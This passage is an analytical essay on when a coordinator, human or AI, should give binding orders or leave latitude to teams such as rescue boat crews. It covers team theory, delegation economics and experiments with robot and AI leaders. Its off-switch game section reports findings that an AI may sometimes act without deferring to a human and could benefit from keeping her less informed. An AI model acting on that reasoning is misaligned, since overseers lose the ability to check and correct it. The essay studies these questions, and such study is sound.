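Giving orders works better than letting the crews decide only if r is greater than 1 − (k/(1 + k))². This threshold is 1 at k = 0, so orders can never do better there, but it falls to 0.75 at k = 1 and 0.36 at k = 4. A coordinator that knows little about each street can therefore still be the right one to give orders if falling out of step does enough harm. The pattern fits the US Army's habit of keeping tight control during river crossings and loosening it afterwards.

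### A plan with latitude

A better arrangement is for the coordinator to send both crews its plan and let each crew adjust the plan to what it sees. The crews then handle the share r as well as they would with complete information, and the remaining share as well as they would alone. The expected loss is 2rk/(1 + 2k) + 2(1 − r)k/(1 + k). For any r and k, this is no higher than the loss under binding orders or with crews alone.

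| Arrangement | k = 1, r = 0.5 | k = 4, r = 0.5 | k = 1, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information for everyone | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Shared plan with latitude to depart from it | 0.83 | 1.24 | 0.70 |
| Crews alone who understand the shared goal | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Binding orders | 1.33 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Crews who ignore each other | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| Binding orders from a coordinator that takes its signal for the truth | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.81 |

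Crews who ignore each other go exactly when conditions on their own streets require, and lose 2k. They have the same local information as the crews who lose 2k/(1 + k), but disregard what the other crew needs. Knowing the purpose of the operation, which armies convey through the commander's intent, therefore reduces the loss by 1.00 at k = 1 and 6.40 at k = 4. Giving people latitude without that knowledge can be far worse than giving them orders.

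The plan with latitude requires each crew to know the plan for the other crews as well as its own. The best rule for crew A is to go at (t1 + k × the time planned for crew B)/(1 + k), where t1 is the best time for its own street. At k = 1, this is halfway between the two times, so if two o'clock is best for crew A's street and the plan has crew B arriving at noon, crew A goes at one. Crew A can't follow this rule if its order covers only its own task, because it won't know crew B's planned time.

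Control theorists have a general version of this arrangement, in which they divide what members know into common information, which everyone has, and private information. An imaginary coordinator who sees only the common information chooses the rules by which members act on their private information. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) calls this the most effective of the available methods and extends it to continuous quantities such as times and distances. The same division can arise from delay. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes work in which sufficiently old measurements have reached everyone while recent ones are still local. In the flood, this morning's map would be common information and the current at the helmsman's feet would be private.

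It is less clear that anyone needs to be in charge. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) solves a class of team problems twice, first for a manager who works out everyone's strategy and then for each member separately. The answers are identical, so the members need no central intervention. Likewise, once the two crews have the coordinator's estimates and know the loss, each can work out the plan without being told. The coordinator's information and arithmetic are useful there, but its authority adds nothing. With forty boats, no crew could do the arithmetic, which is a reason to follow a recommendation from a machine that can, but not to forbid crews from deviating from it.

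### A coordinator that trusts its signal too much

All these results depend on the coordinator knowing how good its signal is, because it should give more cautious orders when its information is poor. For example, when r is 0.5 and the signal suggests that a street is two hours late, a well-calibrated coordinator plans for one hour, because half of what it sees is noise.

A coordinator that treats the signal as the truth plans for the full two hours. Its expected loss under binding orders is 2k/(1 + 2k) + [2(1 + k)/(1 + 2k)] × (1 − r)/r. At r = 0.5 the loss is 2.00 for any k, the same as if both crews went at noon every day without using any information. At r = 0.25 and k = 1 the loss is 4.67, so the coordinator would do better to ignore the signal, even though it still carries information.

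Giving crews latitude prevents much of this damage. If the same overconfident coordinator shares its plan and each crew applies the rule above, the loss at k = 1 and r = 0.5 is 1.00 instead of 2.00. But the crews would also lose 1.00 with no plan, and when r is below 0.5 they would be better off without one. A plan with latitude is guaranteed to be no worse than the alternatives only if the coordinator is calibrated.

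### Unknown r, fallible crews and surprise

In practice, the coordinator has to work out r from a record of how earlier estimates compared with what crews later found, and r may vary by street and by hour.

The model also assumes that crews see their own streets perfectly, which overstates what they know. If each crew's view explains only a share q of the variance in its own ideal time, the threshold for orders falls to q(1 + 2k)/(1 + k)². At k = 1, crews with q = 0.6 should take orders from a coordinator whose r is above 0.45, while the threshold for crews with perfect sight is 0.75. The choice depends on how well the coordinator sees a street compared with the crew, so a poorly informed coordinator may still be the right one to decide when the people on the spot are exhausted, inexperienced or misled by their instruments.

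The model also simplifies by treating the two streets as independent. A flood tends to delay everyone at once, so a crew that finds its own street bad can guess that the other crew's street is bad too. If the two ideal times have a correlation of one half, the loss at k = 1 when crews decide alone falls from 1.00 to 0.67.

Surprise is harder to represent because r is defined only for conditions that somebody thought to include. As a crude version, suppose the signal explains 90 per cent of the variance on ordinary days, but on some days, for a reason nobody planned for, it has no connection with the streets and the coordinator still trusts it as much as before. At k = 1, binding orders lose 0.80 on an ordinary day and 3.20 on a day of surprise. A plan with latitude loses 0.70 and 1.30 respectively, and crews alone lose 1.00 on both.

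In that case, binding orders do worse on average than crews alone once surprises come on more than one day in twelve. The plan with latitude keeps its advantage until surprises come on half of all days. Latitude therefore sacrifices little and protects against events that the coordinator cannot detect. The calculation still understates the problem, because a missing bridge requires a different landing place, not just a different arrival time.

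Waiting for better information also has a drawback, which the model omits. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* recounts that Marschak and Radner treated this as a trade-off between timeliness and completeness. A coordinator that delays its plan until r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 may send it out after the crews have had to leave.

### When the crews and the coordinator want different things

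Real crews have their own interests. A volunteer may want to spare his boat, and a company that runs the coordinator may want more trips per hour than the crews think safe. Some economists have dropped the assumption that everyone shares a goal. Their conclusions bear on who should hold authority and what happens once someone has it.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about possible projects. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she prefers. One who hasn't will rationally accept the subordinate's proposal as long as their interests overlap to some degree, because overruling it risks choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without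 formal authority.

This also applies when an AI only advises and a human official signs off. An official who has much less information than the AI about where forty boats are has good reason to approve whatever it proposes. She can therefore end up rubber-stamping its proposals without any automation bias, and training her to be more vigilant won't stop this unless she also gets information of her own. The same logic protects the crews, because a badly informed coordinator would do well to accept their proposals even if it had the right to refuse them.

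Aghion and Tirole also show that a well-informed superior discourages initiative. If the superior learns the facts with probability E, the subordinate's effort to learn them can affect the decision only with probability 1 − E, because otherwise the superior decides for herself. Human superiors are often overloaded or in a hurry, and Aghion and Tirole list both among the conditions that leave subordinates with real authority and keep them looking. An AI that reads every report is never overloaded in that way. Crews who expect it to overrule them may stop scouting, and the AI relies partly on what they find to know what is happening in the streets. Giving subordinates formal authority restores their incentive, but they will then make some decisions the superior would not have made.

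Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asks whether a superior should delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate or keep it and ask the subordinate for advice. An adviser with different aims slants the advice, so the superior learns only part of what the adviser knows. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information and losing control. Dessein finds that the superior should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty about the situation. A coordinator with worse information should therefore tolerate a greater difference in aims before it stops delegating. This is a theoretical argument for letting authority vary with the quality of information, and it holds even if the crews are not selfless.

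Dessein also found that a superior who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. A rule that crews may depart from the plan only with the coordinator's approval is a veto of this kind. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) builds a model he considers reasonable in which Dessein's finding about vetoes does not hold. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that Dessein's result that delegating is better than asking for advice reverses if the superior can limit how precise the expert's information is. This objection matters less here than Marino's, because few coordinators would want to make a boat crew's information about the river less precise.

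*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies how to coordinate two groups, a problem that neither Dessein's result nor Aghion and Tirole's addresses. Its loss function is the same as the two-crew model's, apart from notation. Two division managers each know their own local conditions. Under centralization, they send messages to a headquarters that observes nothing itself and makes both decisions. Under decentralization, they send messages to each other and each makes one decision. Managers care more about their own division than about the other, and nobody can verify what they say.

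Managers exaggerate whether headquarters makes the decisions or they do. A manager who knows that headquarters will impose a compromise overstates how unusual his conditions are in order to pull the compromise his way. The more coordination matters, the less headquarters responds to local conditions and the more he exaggerates. When the managers make the decisions, a greater need for coordination reduces exaggeration, because each becomes more willing to accommodate the other and gains less by overstating.

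Suppose a manager gives his own division three quarters of the weight and the other division one quarter. By their formulas, at k = 1 he would like headquarters to believe that his conditions are 20 per cent more extreme than they are, and at k = 4, 36 per cent. He would like the other manager to believe that they are 91 per cent more extreme at k = 1, and 63 per cent at k = 4. Headquarters always gets the more truthful account, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as coordination becomes more important.

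Decentralization therefore does better than the two-crew model would suggest. If managers give their own division less than 17/28 (about 61 per cent) of the weight, decentralization beats centralization however important coordination is. Centralization does better only when coordination matters a good deal and the managers are strongly biased. In the two-crew model, a high k favours orders because r stays fixed and the crews cannot talk. Here the managers can talk to each other, and a higher k makes the information headquarters receives less reliable. Alonso and colleagues give the example of General Motors, where in 1923 the president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee in which division engineers exchanged ideas while the division managers kept their authority.

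For this result, Alonso and colleagues assume that headquarters cannot commit in advance to how it will respond to messages, which fits human managers better than software. They note that in models where it can commit, centralization is always at least as good as decentralization. An AI coordinator could publish a fixed rule for weighing crews' reports and keep to it, which would give crews less reason to exaggerate. This would favour central control only if the crews believed the rule would stay in force.

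Partial delegation can also improve reporting. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that an informed subordinate communicates more when he controls one of two complementary activities, and that this can make up for the superior's loss of control. A coordinator that sets the bus timetable might therefore get better reports from crews that choose their own landing places. When the two activities are substitutes, sharing control worsens communication.

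All these models treat authority as a means to better decisions, but people also value it for its own sake. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which people delegated too little and gave up expected earnings to stay in control. An official might refuse to give an AI authority that it would use well. A crew might also depart from a plan because they like deciding for themselves, so counting overrides is a poor way to find out who knew more.

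### How hard it is to find the best rules

The two-crew model has one decision per crew and a solution that fits on a line. Real operations unfold over time, and each action changes what people see next. The standard formal description is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. It consists of

- a set of states the world can be in, with a starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, and the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions;
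- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations given the actions and the new state;
- a reward that depends on the state and everyone's actions, and that all agents share;
- a horizon, the number of steps over which the reward adds up.

Each agent follows a policy that maps everything it has observed so far to its next action. The task is to find the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward. Masters and colleagues place their AI manager in a game closely related to this problem.

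The number of possible policies grows very fast. A crew that acts five times, choosing between two actions each time and getting one yes-or-no observation between actions, has about two billion policies. Two such crews have about 4.6 billion billion possible pairs of policies.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013; journal version 2002) that no shortcut avoids this growth in general. With two or more agents and a limited horizon, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so provably no algorithm can solve it in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. In the worst case, an exact solution probably takes doubly exponential time, where the exponent grows exponentially. The corresponding problem for a single agent with a partial view belongs to an easier class, and known algorithms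 solve it exactly in exponential time.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a decision problem for two agents. Each agent receives one position on a huge grid and must name a tile for it, without knowing which position the other received. The agents lose if their two tiles could not belong to a single consistent pattern. To avoid losing whatever positions they receive, they must agree beforehand on a tiling of the entire grid. Crews who will lose contact face a similar problem because they must agree in advance what each will do in every situation either might meet.

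Bernstein and colleagues also showed that, with three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even when the agents' observations would reveal the complete state if combined. The difficulty comes from the agents' separation. An AI coordinator with working radios can combine the observations, and it then faces the single-agent problem, in which it can plan from one running estimate of the situation. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that separated agents generally have no such single estimate. The strongest computational argument for a central coordinator therefore applies only while communications work.

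These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and a good plan for a flood need not be exactly optimal. Some kinds of problem are also much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that, for teams whose combined observations reveal the state, the complexity drops sharply when no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see. With a single common goal state and uniform costs, such a problem becomes tractable. This gives some mathematical support to van Creveld's advice to divide a task into parts that need little information from one another. It also suggests that, before the boats leave, a coordinator should work on planning the crews' tasks so that they don't interfere with each other.

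Language models don't solve these problems exactly either. *TeamGym* (2026), an environment for testing and training teams of language-model agents, drops several of team theory's idealisations, including that someone can compute the best joint policy beforehand and that members can pass on everything relevant. Its agents have to pick out what matters from long source material and put it into short messages. An agent with limited attention may fail to report a fact that is in its own documents, so a coordinator may take in much less than it receives.

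### When an AI should wait for a person

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, concerns a single decision shared between a human and an AI. The AI can take an action, wait for the human to allow or forbid it, or switch itself off. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows which one it is. If she is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never gains by deciding without her, and its uncertainty about what she wants gives it a reason to wait.

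In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a human and an AI each see something the other does not. In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

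| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and forbidding it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because legacy code can do little harm and the human can infer from being asked that the code is modern. So even an AI with exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational human may do best by sometimes not deferring to her.

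Garber and colleagues prove that when one side's observations add nothing to what the other side sees, the better-informed side can make every decision, even if it is far from knowing everything. A side that can report everything it observes can also safely leave the decision to the other. Neither condition holds for Crew B and the flood coordinator while the radio is down, because only one knows about the bridge and only the other knows about the church. When the radio works and each can tell the other everything relevant, it matters much less which of them decides.

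Between the extremes, giving the human more information or the AI less can, counterintuitively, make the AI defer less often in the best joint policy. In a variant of the file example, when the human learns her full version number instead of only its first digit, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 and the AI stops asking about one of the two types of code. Letting the AI send a limited message can also reduce deference. Adding sensors on the human side or removing them from the AI's therefore does not by itself secure human control.

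These gains depend on the human drawing the right conclusion from the AI's choice to ask her. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from that choice. Giving her more information can then lower the joint payoff, and an AI that picks what she sees could have an incentive to keep her less informed. This is a concern wherever a coordinator decides what appears on the crews' screens.

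Acting without asking is close to a binding order on the ladder of authority, and waiting is close to an assignment that a crew may refuse. The game therefore suggests that the right rung can change between decisions, depending on what the AI has seen, and that crews need to know the rule for changing it. If the coordinator makes an order binding only when it has evidence of a danger the crew can't see, the crew can infer from a refusable order that the coordinator has no such evidence.

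Garber and colleagues assume that the game lasts one round, that consulting the human carries no penalty, that the human is rational, and that she and the AI receive identical payoffs. They leave open how often their counterintuitive examples occur in practice. They also caution that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so an AI that bypasses her to maximise it may do something she would object to. For example, it is easy to leave out a boat crew's wish to have the final say over its own safety. A coordinator that ignores this wish when it computes when to overrule the crew will choose the wrong moments.

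## Experiments in which a machine leads people

Hughes and Habli found only two experiments in which an AI managed others, and none with an external manager. An external manager directs a team from outside it, as a coordinator for rescue boats would. In 18 of the 54 experiments they reviewed, the person accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and made the final decision. Experiments on synthetic teammates don't fill this gap, because the software is one member of the crew and does not lead the others.

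Several experiments outside this count give a machine, usually called a robot or agent, some kind of leading role. Some researchers asked people whether they liked the machine or found it fair, some recorded whether people did what it told them, and some scored how well the team did. A machine can do well on one measure and poorly on another, since people may like a leader that slows them down or obey one they have just watched fail.

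### Advice to search-and-rescue teams

ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) was a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build AI that helps people work together. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its experiments, in which 113 teams of three searched for injured people in a partly collapsed building simulated in the video game Minecraft. Each team had two 17-minute missions.

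The game's designers deliberately split the information among the players. Only the medic could identify a victim's type of injury, which determined where the victim had to go. The engineer cleared rubble, and only the engineer's map showed which rooms were likely to collapse. The transporter moved fastest and could tell from a distance whether a room held a victim. The players talked over a voice link and put down markers that appeared on a shared map. New rubble blocked some routes during the first mission, and the shared map failed during the second.

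Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI advisers that separate research groups had built. The AI advisers didn't know where the victims were, which route was best or where the building might collapse. But they could watch what every player did and see what was in each player's field of view, so they knew roughly what the three players had seen between them. The flood coordinator would be in a similar position with a camera on every boat but no gauge readings. The AI could only give advice, and only about how to work together.

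Bendell and colleagues scored the second mission and compared the types of adviser only for the strongest and weakest teams, just over 50 in all. They identified these teams from tests of gaming skill, sense of direction and social ability. Overall, the type of adviser made no reliable difference to these teams' mission scores. But weak teams did better with an AI adviser than with none, and gained about as much from it as from a human one. Strong teams did best with a human adviser, and the AI advisers may have lowered their scores. Bendell and colleagues did not establish why, though a team that already coordinates well has less to gain from advice and still has to spend time reading it.

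The clearest benefit of having an adviser was that teams lost less time to trapped players. A player who walked into an unstable room could be trapped until the engineer dug them out. Bendell and colleagues attribute the extra time lost by teams without an adviser to poorer communication about threats. The engineer's map, like the flood coordinator's gauge readings, shows one member of the team a hazard that the others can't see. The adviser seems to have helped teams pass on that kind of warning, even though it had no authority.

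These comparisons include at most 15 teams without an adviser and 14 with a human one, and Bendell and colleagues split these small groups further into strong and weak teams. They also pooled six quite different AIs. Some used Bayesian models of what each player believed, and others used neural networks trained on earlier games, so a current language model might well give better advice. Every team lost its map in the scored mission, so the experiment cannot show whether advisers matter more when information gets worse.

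The players' ratings of the AI's advice were a poor guide to their results. Teams with good social ability but weak gaming skills rated the advice most reasonable and generally did worst. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined such ratings on a larger scale in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, which analysed 1,095 bomb-disposal missions from a later ASIST experiment. The 276 participants again worked in teams of three with an AI adviser. A bomb could need tools of three colours and each player could carry only two, so the players had to plan together.

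Players who scored well had a higher opinion of their own teamwork, but their scores explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how they rated the adviser. They may not have counted the adviser as part of the team. Most players were young men, and one person took part in 131 missions, so other groups might react differently. An organisation that used such ratings to decide how much authority to give an AI would still learn very little about whether the AI was helping.

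### Robots that hand out the work

Assigning tasks gives a machine more authority, and a machine leader has done well at it. In 2015, Matthew Gombolay and colleagues at MIT published a set of experiments in which people worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch parts and assemble kits. In the first, with 24 participants, the researchers compared three ways of controlling the schedule: the participant assigned every task, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned everything.

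Gombolay and colleagues found that a robot scheduled work faster than people did, and that participants preferred to let it assign everything. The researchers had expected people to be happiest with shared control. They concluded that people would rather belong to an efficient team than have a say in the schedule, if having a say slows the team down. They also found that people valued human teammates more than robotic ones, but that authority over coordination raised a robot's standing more than a human teammate's.

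This is the best experimental support for letting a machine assign work, and it combines good performance with willing followers. But conditions were close to ideal for the machine, because the list of tasks was fixed and the robot had what it needed to plan them. Participants gave up a calculation that computers do better, but never had to give up a judgement based on something only they could see, such as a missing bridge.

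In later experiments, published in 2017, Gombolay and colleagues found that people knew less about what their teammates were doing when the robot had more control over the schedule. This could do harm in the flood, where a crew that loses contact still has to fit its work with that of the other crews.

A schedule can be efficient without seeming fair. In Chang and colleagues' virtual bakery, the robot used each participant's speed in a practice session to decide who should decorate the easy cookies and who should decorate the difficult ones. One version maximised output, while another tried to even out how often the two workers got tasks they were good at and liked. Teams finished about 25 cookies with the efficient robot and 19 with the fair one.

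The fair robot should have scored 7 out of 7 for overall fairness by the designers' formula, but participants gave it 3.3, not much more than the 2.7 they gave the efficient robot. Their comments suggested that they also judged fairness by how difficult the tasks were, which the formula left out. The harm was trivial here, but the formula had the same flaw as a map that doesn't record whether a bridge is standing. Even with perfect measurements of the workers' speeds, a robot following that formula could have missed what they cared about.

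Chang and colleagues then wrote a new formula that gave weight to both output and equity, and told participants what each robot took into account. The gap in output narrowed to about 16 cookies versus 14, and both robots scored about 5 for overall fairness. Of the four people the researchers asked, two would have picked the efficient robot for the next job and two the other robot.

With so few participants, these results are hints at most. The participants in the second study were also always the more capable worker, and the efficient robot gave them their best task in all eight rounds and never gave it to their partner. The partner was software, so the study did not test what a slower human worker would think. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Claure and colleagues in which weaker players found it unfair to get at most a quarter of the turns but accepted a limit of a third. That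 suggests a coordinator could often win acceptance by giving up a little efficiency so that the same crew doesn't always get the worst job.

### Following a robot through smoke

In an emergency, people have little time to check a guide's advice, and it comes close to being an order. In a study reported in 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead each participant through a building to a meeting room. It took half of them there efficiently and the other half on a pointless detour. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out of the room, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier, although they could have left by the door they had come in through.

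The researchers then tested less reliable robots with a few people. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had entered.

People can therefore obey a machine after seeing good reason to doubt it, but the main experiment doesn't show that they would obey any instruction. The back exit was a plausible way out, so following the robot was not obviously a mistake. Participants were in a university building with researchers nearby, and may have assumed that nobody would let a robot lead them into danger. Only about 13 of them had seen the robot perform badly, and a group that small could contain no refusers by chance even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot.

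In a study published in 2017, Robinette and two colleagues got a different result using a virtual maze. People's stated trust in a guide robot fell by about half after it performed poorly, and those who lost trust in it were much less likely to use it again. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell why people were more forgiving in the real building, but the smoke, the time pressure and the physical robot are all possible reasons. At the least, the contrast is a reason not to rely on simulated emergencies to predict how readily people will override a machine in real ones.

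A boat crew is better placed to resist a wrong order than a visitor in an unfamiliar corridor, because its members can talk to each other, have some experience of water, and can see the river. But a tired volunteer crew at night may be closer to Robinette's participants. The right to refuse an assignment protects a crew only if the crew uses it, so anyone who relies on refusals to catch a coordinator's mistakes should first test how often crews refuse wrong orders.

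### Choosing who acts

The experiments so far fix the machine's role in advance, but in *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models chose each turn whether to act themselves or have a person act. The model and the person each controlled a figure in a five-by-five maze, and the team won if either figure reached the exit within ten turns. Only one figure could move per turn. The model saw the whole maze and both figures, while the person saw only the squares around their own figure.

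At each turn, the model could move its own figure, give the person the turn and recommend a direction, or give the person the turn without a recommendation. The model decided who moved, but the person could ignore its recommendation about where to go.

Li and colleagues varied the starting positions. Either the model's figure was five moves from the exit and the person's was seven, or the reverse, or both were five moves away. They didn't tell the model who was closer. They also had each model solve 50 mazes alone, because a model that often turns to its partner may be making good use of the partner or may be unable to find the way itself.

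The human partners were four of the paper's own authors. Each played 120 games, for a total of 480, or 40 for every combination of model and starting position.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | First turn given to the person, model closer | First turn given to the person, equal distance | First turn given to the person, person closer | Games the team won, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
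| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 45% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone mostly gave the person the first turn when the person was closer, and almost never did otherwise. Command R, a much weaker model from 2024, was instead more likely to involve the person when the distances were equal than when the person was closer.

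None of the models began by giving the person a turn without a recommendation, and they rarely did so later. This was reasonable for the three capable models, since they could see the whole maze and the person could not. It is more worrying in Command R, which guided the person on more than 60 per cent of turns even though fewer than half of the directions it proposed for either figure led closer to the exit. A person who saw only a few squares would often have had no way to tell that the directions were poor.

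The authors played the game themselves. This matters less for the main result, which concerns the model's first choice, made before the person had done anything. The share of games won is more open to doubt, because the authors knew what they were studying and may have followed good advice more readily than strangers would. Li and colleagues also used the same ten mazes for all four players, so the 40 first choices in each group are far from 40 independent tests.

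The larger limitation, for an AI coordinator, is that the person had no information about the maze that the model lacked. The person's only advantage was a shorter route, and Garber and colleagues' theory already implies that the better-informed side can safely make every decision in such a case. The models showed that they could recognise when someone else was better placed to act, as any coordinator must, but they did not have to recognise when someone else was better informed. Researchers could test this with a small change, removing a passage from the real maze but leaving it on the model's map. When the person ran into the new wall, the researchers could see whether the model changed its plan or kept recommending the same direction.

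### Asking for scattered facts

When nobody has all the facts, a leader has to get them from other people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested how well human leaders do this. They used "hidden profile" puzzles, in which each member of a group holds some clues that the others don't, so nobody can solve the puzzle alone. One puzzle asks for the cause of a fault in a machine. A leader questions three followers and then divides 100 points among five possible answers according to how likely each one is. Sometimes the clues leave two answers equally likely, and the best response is to give 50 points to each.

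In the experiment, 249 leaders each led six different groups of people and six groups in which language models played the followers. The researchers assigned human followers at random and tested everyone's individual skills beforehand, so they could separate a leader's contribution from the luck of having skilled followers.

Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10 per cent. The weaker leaders typically gave answers close to what someone would have given without talking to the team. Most of the gap remained after the researchers allowed for the leaders' puzzle-solving ability, intelligence and typing speed.

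Good leaders asked more questions than bad ones, and the conversation in their teams passed back and forth more often. They also said "we" and "us" more, but they didn't write more overall. Leaders who judged their own performance more accurately tended to contribute more to their human teams, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. Overconfident people were more eager to lead. If the same held for AI systems, a record of accurate self-assessment would be a better reason than a confident manner to give one more authority.

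The task is closer to the flood than the others are in one respect, because the followers know things that the leader needs and must ask for. Unlike in the flood, the clues are true and don't go out of date, and everyone can be reached. The followers also know that their clues are relevant, whereas a helmsman may not realise that a change in the current is worth reporting.

Weidmann and colleagues replaced the followers with AI but kept human leaders, so their results show what an AI leader would have to do but not whether it can. Their puzzles would suit a test in which an AI leads three people by questioning them, because each puzzle has a correct answer and the researchers already know how human leaders perform. A language model can ask as many questions as needed and can question all three people at once. It is harder to predict whether it would ask the right questions and accept answers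 that contradict its earlier conclusions.

How people can reply would also matter. Some leaders told Weidmann and colleagues that strong human followers were better to work with than the AI ones, because they filtered information and sometimes suggested a better approach to the puzzle. In the ASIST bomb-disposal missions, by contrast, players could answer the AI adviser only by choosing from replies it had prepared. The designers did this to avoid misunderstandings, but it left players no way to report a fact that the replies didn't cover. Crew B could have used such a menu to report the missing bridge only if one of the replies mentioned it.

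### Attitudes to AI bosses

Two sets of experiments from Taha Yasseri's group in Dublin tested how people judge an AI manager after it makes a decision about them. In Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, 2,505 participants across two experiments played an online puzzle game in groups. They were told that an AI manager would pick the best player, who would get a 50 pence bonus, but the choice was actually random. The manager gave no instructions during the game, so these experiments concern an AI that evaluates people rather than directs them.

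In the experiment that described the manager only in words, winning or losing had the largest effect on every rating. Winners thought the manager fairer, more competent and a better leader than losers did, although it had chosen between them at random. The description mattered too, mainly to losers, who were more forgiving when they had read that the manager had "strong problem-solving abilities" than when they had read that it sometimes struggled with complex problems.

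That makes sense if the description is true, but here participants learned nothing from it about how the manager had chosen. An AI coordinator with an impressive introduction might likewise keep the goodwill of crews even when it gives them bad assignments. A crew sent to the hardest street will probably rate the coordinator poorly, no matter how good the reasons for the assignment are.

*Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found signs of gender bias. Participants penalised managers labelled as female after an unfavourable result, particularly when the manager was also labelled as an AI. The 2026 text experiment found no effect of gender. When Han and colleagues showed participants a face instead of a description, participants, especially winners, rated feminine-looking AI managers as more competent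 and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones. The direction of the bias seems to depend on how the manager is presented, which is a reason to give an AI coordinator neither a gender nor a face.

Most American adults say they don't want an AI boss. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked them whether they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. Power Systems Design, a trade publication, reports that 80 per cent said no and 15 per cent said yes. ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026) gives the sample as 1,397 people. A Rutgers University survey found a milder version of this preference. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that people were more open to AI that assists with some high-stakes decisions than to AI that makes them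 alone.

These answers contrast with the experiments, in which people were happy to let one robot plan their work and followed another through smoke. Part of the difference must be what was at stake. Gombolay's participants gave up control of a schedule for a short session, whereas Quinnipiac asked about a job, where a supervisor can affect someone's income and hours. People who already take instructions from an AI at work, such as the staff of the first AI-run shops, may have different views from either group. The poll question also left open whether workers could refuse a task, so the results don't separate people who object to binding orders from people who would not want an AI to draw up the rota even if they could change it.

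## Experiments on teams whose automation fails or meets the unexpected

Most experiments on machine-led teams give the machine accurate information throughout. Researchers who study failure let a team settle into a task, then remove a display, corrupt a message, make the machine behave incorrectly or introduce an unexpected event. They measure whether and how quickly the team recovers.

In *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, Simpson, Nalepka and colleagues (2022) studied ten teams of four. Three players chased runaway robots across a virtual desert while the fourth flew a drone and had an accurate map. Fog cut the ground players' clear view from more than 150 metres to about 10, and teams reorganised their conversation to keep track of events. The roles resemble those of the boat crews and their coordinator, but the map stayed accurate throughout,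 so the experiment did not test the flood coordinator's problem, which would require a faulty map.

A team's recovery from a failure is hard to score. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, studied teams that photographed targets from a simulated drone. One of their measures subtracts a team's efficiency on the target where something failed from its efficiency on the next target. A team that falls to 400 points and returns to 900 would score 500, but a team that stays at 900 would score 0, the same as a team stuck at 300. They therefore also measured relaxation time, which is how long a team takes to reorganise and settle after a failure, by recording 39 signals every second from the messages, the controls and the aircraft. In two experiments, the timing of the reorganisation was consistently related to how efficiently teams handled targets, but less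 consistently to their overall mission scores.

### A machine in the pilot's seat

Grimm and colleagues' drone task comes from a long research programme on "synthetic teammates" led by Nancy Cooke, with Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and others. A navigator plans the route, a pilot controls speed and altitude, and a photographer operates the camera. They communicate only by text. Each has information the others lack, so a good photograph takes three exchanges. The navigator tells the pilot about the target, the pilot and photographer agree on a speed and altitude, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

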